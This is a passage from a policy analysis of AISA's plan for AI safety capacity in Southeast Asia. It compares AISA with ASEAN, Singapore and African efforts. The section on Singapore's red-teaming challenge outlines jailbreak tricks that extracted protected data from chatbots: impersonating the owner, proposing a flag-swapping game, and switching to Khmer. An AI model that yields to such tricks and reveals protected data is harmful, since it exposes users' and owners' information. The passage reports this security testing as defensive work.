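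Three similar exercises in Europe give some idea of what such an event can reveal. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues brought together 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France to play cabinet members (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In the first round, criminals launched large-scale cyberattacks using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had funded. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model, which had few safeguards and which anyone could download and run.

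The officials had no agreed threshold for calling an AI incident a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. National agencies did not know how exposed their critical infrastructure was. Governments had no independent way to assess the model and relied on what the developer chose to tell them. International negotiations were too slow to help. A ministry could work on the first two problems now, at modest cost, and a good playbook for Southeast Asia would probably begin with them.

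Southeast Asian officials would face a harder version of this scenario. In the first round, the European governments had some power over a company they had funded, but they lost it with the open-weight model. Most Southeast Asian governments have no frontier developer to put pressure on, so they would start with roughly as little power as the Europeans had at the end. Under AISA's plan, regulators could call one another to compare attacks and warn their neighbours, but two regulators who depend on a Californian company for information can't verify much between them. None of the speakers AISA announced for the India session came from an AI developer. A regional liaison network should include the companies, or at least have an agreed way to get answers from them quickly.

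History offers some support for preparing early. In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that serious international rules usually follow a disaster. They examine the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to new international banking rules; the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks, which led countries to strengthen their national cyber authorities; and the COVID-19 pandemic. They conclude that governments respond best when they can use institutions, experts and monitoring systems that already exist. Their recommendations include diplomatic back-channels and networks of experts, which are very close to AISA's approach.

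Wilkinson and colleagues also disagree with AISA about the pandemic. AISA cites it as proof that governments know how to cooperate in a crisis, whereas the paper calls the response to COVID-19 "disjointed" and treats it as a warning. The paper's view is more convincing, because health officials had years of contact with one another before 2020, and many governments still closed borders and competed for supplies. Contacts help people exchange information, but they don't make governments act on it when their interests conflict. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to go well beyond introducing officials to one another and give AI safety institutes formal powers and money for crises.

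Their paper argues from a few historical cases, and it isn't fully independent of AISA. Chatham House was AISA's partner in Geneva, and Krasodomski spoke at the launch of AISA's 2025 report, as the Brookings programme shows. The European exercises were independent, although two of the organisations behind them, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila, co-hosted AISA's reception in India. The exercises identified weaknesses, but nobody has yet shown that officials who took part in one handle a real AI incident better.

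### Outputs and outcomes

AISA's outputs are its report, policy database, courses and events. It says it has engaged 2,000 or more professionals, about half of whom could have come from the 2024–2025 roundtables. An outcome would be a change in what governments do, such as a new law, a regulator's revised procedure or a faster response to an incident. No public source links any such change to AISA's work.

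There is some evidence that AISA builds lasting relationships, which is a good sign for a network that depends on trust. Wan Sie Lee contributed to the 2025 report, spoke at its launch and joined the India session six months later. But Lee already ran AI governance and safety at a well-funded regulator, so repeated contact with officials in Phnom Penh or Vientiane would be stronger evidence that AISA is building capacity where there is little.

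Even a clear policy change would be hard to credit to AISA, because other organisations train the same governments and could plausibly claim to have helped. According to APCICT's *AI Essentials for Policymakers and Civil Servants*, a United Nations centre ran a three-day course in Manila in January 2026 at the Philippine Senate's request. The London School of Economics says it followed in February with training on AI bills then before the legislature.

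AISA could get better evidence without a large budget. When a course has more applicants than places, it could choose participants by lottery and contact both groups six months later, as the Pakistani trials did. It could send both groups the same mock incident report and see who spots the missing information and who contacts the right agency. This test would cost far less than the India project. AISA would still learn little about catastrophic risk, but it would find out whether the first step of its plan works.

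### Where the plan could fail

Staff turnover is the simplest threat. If a trained official moves to the transport ministry, their knowledge and contacts go with them. The econometrics trial followed officials for about six months, which is shorter than many government postings. Tang's network would help if countries assigned the role of AI contact to an office, so that a successor inherited it. Regular drills would also help by exposing outdated contact lists.

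Weak implementation would do more damage, and Chua and colleagues say programmes to develop AI talent are often discussed but rarely put in place. They suggest secondments, internships and placements for researchers inside government, which give officials more practice than a workshop can. But these cost money every year, and a donor grant usually ends after one or two. A government that won't pay for the posts itself will probably lose the capacity when the grant runs out.

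ASEAN's consensus rule would hardly slow a warning between two regulators, but it could delay a common safety standard or a joint response to a crisis. The European officials found international negotiations too slow in a fictional crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest drafting agreements in advance that governments can activate when something goes wrong. That would suit ASEAN, since its members could take a year to agree on what counts as an AI incident and whom to notify, instead of negotiating both during an emergency.

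## How does AISA's approach compare with other regional and Global South efforts?

A new ASEAN network on AI safety and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, both government bodies, have aims that overlap with AISA's. The Singapore AI Safety Hub, a non-profit, supports people who want to work on AI safety. African researchers have proposed a programme similar to AISA's for their own continent, and in 2025 the University of Cape Town helped to open a hub for it. These efforts differ more in whom they can reach and whether they have formal authority than in what they hope to achieve.

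| Effort | Main audience | Risks it puts first | Main activities | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISA | Asian officials, regulators and legislators | Mostly societal, with some work on catastrophic risk | Courses, policy research, meetings, crisis exercises | None |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | ASEAN's member governments | AI risks in general | Planned: shared expertise, policy guidance, capacity-building | Backing of ASEAN's leaders, in an advisory role |
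| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Technical staff, researchers and developers | Failures across languages, data leaks, effects on users | Testing and research | Government body, tied to a regulator |
| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | Universities, governments, civil society | Disinformation and synthetic content | Research, policy development, capacity-building | None |
| Singapore AI Safety Hub | People entering the field | Risks from advanced AI | Community-building | None |

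### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

On paper, the Network is very close to what AISA wants for the region. ASEAN's leaders created it by declaration on 26 October 2025, two months after the Brookings report. Its job is to support ASEAN's senior digital officials and its working group on AI, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. It would pool expertise, guide policy and bring in universities, civil society and companies. Malaysia chaired ASEAN that year and had made the Network a goal of its chairmanship, so the idea probably didn't come from AISA. Writing before the declaration, Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy institute, hoped the Network would also make national approaches more compatible and give ASEAN one voice abroad (KRI, 2025), two hopes AISA shares.

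Progress since then has been slow. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, promised a headquarters in Kuala Lumpur by early 2026, according to The Star's *Asean AI Safety Network regional HQ to be established in KL* (2025). In January 2026, ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the declaration and Gobind confirmed the location, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). But by early December 2026 there was still no public sign that the secretariat had opened.

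One reason may be that ASEAN's chair changes every year and each chair has its own projects. The Philippines took over in 2026. The long passages on the economy and digital policy in ASEAN's (2026) statement after its May summit don't mention the Network. They describe AI mainly as a tool for small businesses, health services and research, and welcome a Philippine plan for a hub to help small firms use it. Singapore chairs next. Its minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, wants to continue the work with small firms and make it easier to move data across borders (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). She also plans to bring the region's approaches to AI governance closer together (Goh, 2026, *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair*). That could revive the Network, although Singapore seems to put AI adoption first.

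Japan launched a partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026). Japan already supports a centre that trains ASEAN officials in cybersecurity, so it has experience running long-term programmes of this kind. The partnership could pay for something like SAFER, the taskforce that Chua and colleagues proposed. Japan could just as well build its own courses, which would leave AISA with less to do.

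### Singapore's testers

The Singapore AI Safety Institute has staff, money and a finished body of work, all of which the Network lacks. A research centre at Nanyang Technological University does the technical work, and IMDA, the media and technology regulator, handles policy and foreign partners. The institute's *About Us* page lists the centre's grant as $50 million, starting in October 2022. If that is in Singapore dollars, it roughly matches the US$37 million that Chua and colleagues attribute to the institute. If both figures refer to the same money, the US$37 million overstates what Singapore spends on AI safety, because the grant also covers other "trust technologies", such as tools that let businesses share data safely.

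Much of the institute's testing concerns languages other than English. It runs red-teaming challenges, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. In the first, in late 2024, participants from nine Asian countries looked for harmful stereotypes. In the second, in 2026, over 80 participants from 14 countries tried to make simulated AI apps reveal protected data. Each app held a hidden "flag", and participants scored by extracting it, first in English and then in regional languages.

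Simple tricks often worked. Some participants got data by claiming to be the app's owner, or by proposing a game in which each side revealed its flag. The same request could fail once and succeed the next time, so passing a single test is weak evidence that an app is safe. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes one app tested in two languages. A participant needed just over an hour and 58 techniques to extract the data in English, while one question in Khmer, about whether the app knew any special words, was enough.

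This gives Ee and Kraprayoon's argument about less common languages some of the evidence it lacked, though it is only one example, and IMDA picked it. The participant may also have learned from the English attempt what to ask for, and leaking a secret word is a different failure from explaining how to build a weapon. But the full results pointed the same way, with the institute's summary reporting inadequate protection across languages. An IMDA official says in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* that guardrails which look robust in English "can quietly fail" when users switch languages. A Cambodian regulator can already act on that finding, for instance by asking any company that sells a chatbot to a ministry for test results in Khmer.

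The institute has also begun to test AI agents. With its South Korean counterpart, it gave agents 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service and checked whether they leaked data. Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) reports that some agents finished the job correctly but still mishandled the data, so a business that checks only the result could miss the breach. These tests don't yet address catastrophic risk, but they build the skills a government would need to test more dangerous behaviour. AISA's courses for generalists can't build those skills.

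AISA should be more concerned about who took part in the 2026 challenge than about its technical work. Every Southeast Asian country except Timor-Leste participated, as did China, India, Japan and South Korea. Ministries from Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines sent observers, and so did ASEAN's working group on AI. AISA's India session had a much narrower reach in the region. Singapore's government seems to be ahead in building working relationships with officials in Cambodia and Laos, and it gives them something practical to do together.

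The Singapore AI Safety Hub has no official role and works mainly with people who want careers in AI safety, whereas AISA runs a programme for ministries. In September 2026 one of the Hub's staff argued that Singapore should help to influence how fast the most capable AI systems advance. This responds to catastrophic risk more directly than anything in AISA's programme, but it is much harder for a country without frontier developers to carry out. Still, a slower pace is a smaller request than the halt that Singapore's foreign minister ruled out. AISA would find it awkward to make the same argument because it needs the trust of governments that mostly want more AI.

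### The African comparison

The closest parallel to AISA's plan comes from Africa, partly because the two share an author. Three months before AISA's report, Chinasa Okolo co-wrote *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (2025), also for Brookings. In it, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo argue that advanced AI is likely to harm Africa disproportionately and that the continent needs its own experts, both to deal with the risks and to take part in international rule-making. They want the Africa AI Council to set up a temporary working group to advise on AI safety. SAFER would also be a temporary group of experts under a regional body.

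Wiaterek and colleagues' plan for Africa opens with the risks of advanced AI, whereas Chua and colleagues' plan for Southeast Asia puts foundations first. Africa has fewer resources than Southeast Asia, so a lack of money can't fully explain AISA's order. If a plan for Africa can put advanced AI first, one for Southeast Asia could too, although putting a risk first in a policy paper requires much less money than putting it first in a budget.

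Other African researchers have since added detail to the plan. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, published in August 2025, proposes a continental institute that would test locally designed tools, help regulators and represent Africa abroad. The UCT AI Initiative's summary, which has the same title, also includes tests in at least 25 African languages and a yearly safety forum under the African Union. No African country had a dedicated safety institute, and only 26.8% of the African states in one assessment showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, a figure quoted in Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025).

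The University of Cape Town and the Global Centre on AI Governance launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security on 28 September 2025, according to TechAfrica News' *University of Cape Town Launches Landmark African Hub for AI Safety* (2025). Like AISA, the hub does research, works on policy and builds capacity, but has no power over governments. Its priorities are narrower and more local. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* stresses harm to marginalised groups, particularly women and girls who face AI-generated images and disinformation. The hub is therefore clearer than AISA about whom it wants to protect first. AISA's broad wording helps it work with more governments but makes success harder to recognise.

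### Is there a Southeast Asian model?

AISA thinks other regions can learn from Southeast Asia. Chua and colleagues describe a "Southeast Asian way" of governing AI safety, in which countries adapt international practice to local conditions, cooperate through a regional body, involve many groups in making policy and use open-source tools. They offer it as a reference point for the rest of the Global Majority, but accept that regions differ in infrastructure, research and institutions.

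Local adaptation is sensible advice, but it isn't unique to Southeast Asia. African researchers were independently recommending much the same thing at the same time. Southeast Asia's open-source tools are more useful to other regions. Singapore's testing software, Moonshot, is free, so a lab in Nairobi could run it now. The lab would still have to write its own tests in Swahili or Amharic, which is slow and requires people who know both the language and how models fail. A region with little research capacity would get stuck at this step.

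Regional cooperation looks even harder to copy, because so much of it depends on Singapore. Singapore leads ASEAN's working group, runs the red-teaming challenge and conducts joint tests with Japan, Canada and South Korea. The African Union has 55 members but no obvious equivalent to Singapore. Kenya and South Africa are among the few African states already active on AI safety, but neither has Singapore's budget. Southeast Asia's own network is also still unproven. The African Union already has a continental AI strategy, so ASEAN might have something to learn from Africa about institutions.

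Infrastructure is a weak point in both places. ASEAN's leaders welcomed the region's first shared high-performance computing facility, which is open to all members and provides 4.2 petaflops. This is tiny compared with the clusters that train frontier models. It would be enough to test smaller open-weight models in regional languages, which is a good use for it, but it would not make the region independent of the large technology companies.

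AISA's report views working with those companies favourably. They own the models and employ most of the people who understand them, so there are good reasons to work with them. Google was one of two developers that supported Singapore's red-teaming challenge. But some leaders in the region are wary. In November 2026 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said that global technology corporations must not dictate how AI develops or who governs it, according to The Star's *Stronger AI safeguards needed* (2026). Malaysia wants those same companies' data centres, so his statement was probably as much a bargaining position as a principle.

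At a February 2026 roundtable, summarised in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), the Kenyan diplomat Philip Thigo warned against systems that create dependency instead of capacity, and that take African data while the profits go elsewhere. A ministry could easily become dependent in this way if one company supplied its software, its computing and the training that taught its staff to judge both. Governments can still choose the tests themselves and publish the results when a company helps them get access to models, and the "Southeast Asian way" would be a better guide for other regions if it required this.

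### What does AISA add?

AISA is also one of several organisations that teach Asian officials about AI. Others include the UN centre, the London School of Economics (LSE) and Clingendael, a Dutch institute that trains diplomats. For a general introduction, AISA has no obvious advantage. The UN course was much longer than AISA's morning session for parliamentarians, and the LSE tied its teaching to bills, which is probably more effective than another overview.

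AISA's subject matter is more distinctive. Its course with the Cooperative AI Foundation and its planned workshops on extreme scenarios would set it apart from providers that teach only ethics principles or the use of AI in government. But it isn't clear how much time the other providers give to frontier or catastrophic risk, and AISA puts societal risks first when it advises governments. If the UN centre added two good sessions on loss of control, much of the difference could disappear. AISA might do more good by writing those sessions and giving them to the UN than by recruiting a separate class.

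Crisis preparation is harder for the others to take over. Singapore's institute can find out that an app leaks data in Khmer, but deciding who warns whom and what a minister should do in the first hour is political work. ASEAN already has a regional computer emergency response team, launched in October 2024, with a system for sharing information among members. AISA could ask that team to add AI incidents to its drills, which would be quicker than building a new network and would give the exercises a permanent host.

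AISA's unofficial status helps here too. AISA could put Audrey Tang of Taiwan on a panel about regional crisis contacts. An ASEAN body could hardly do the same without upsetting China, and Taiwan was not among the 14 participants in Singapore's challenge. A non-profit can also keep working on frontier risk in a year when ASEAN's chair prefers to focus on small businesses. However, ministries have no obligation to respond to AISA.

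AISA still has a role, though a smaller one than its three programmes suggest. It could leave introductory teaching to organisations with more time and money, and work on what happens after a test reveals a problem. It could start with the ministries that sent observers to Singapore's challenge. They have seen the apps fail, and most probably have nobody whose job is to respond with a purchasing rule, a public warning or a call to the developer. AISA could spend a few weeks with each ministry working on these responses, and a good time to try would be while Singapore chairs ASEAN.
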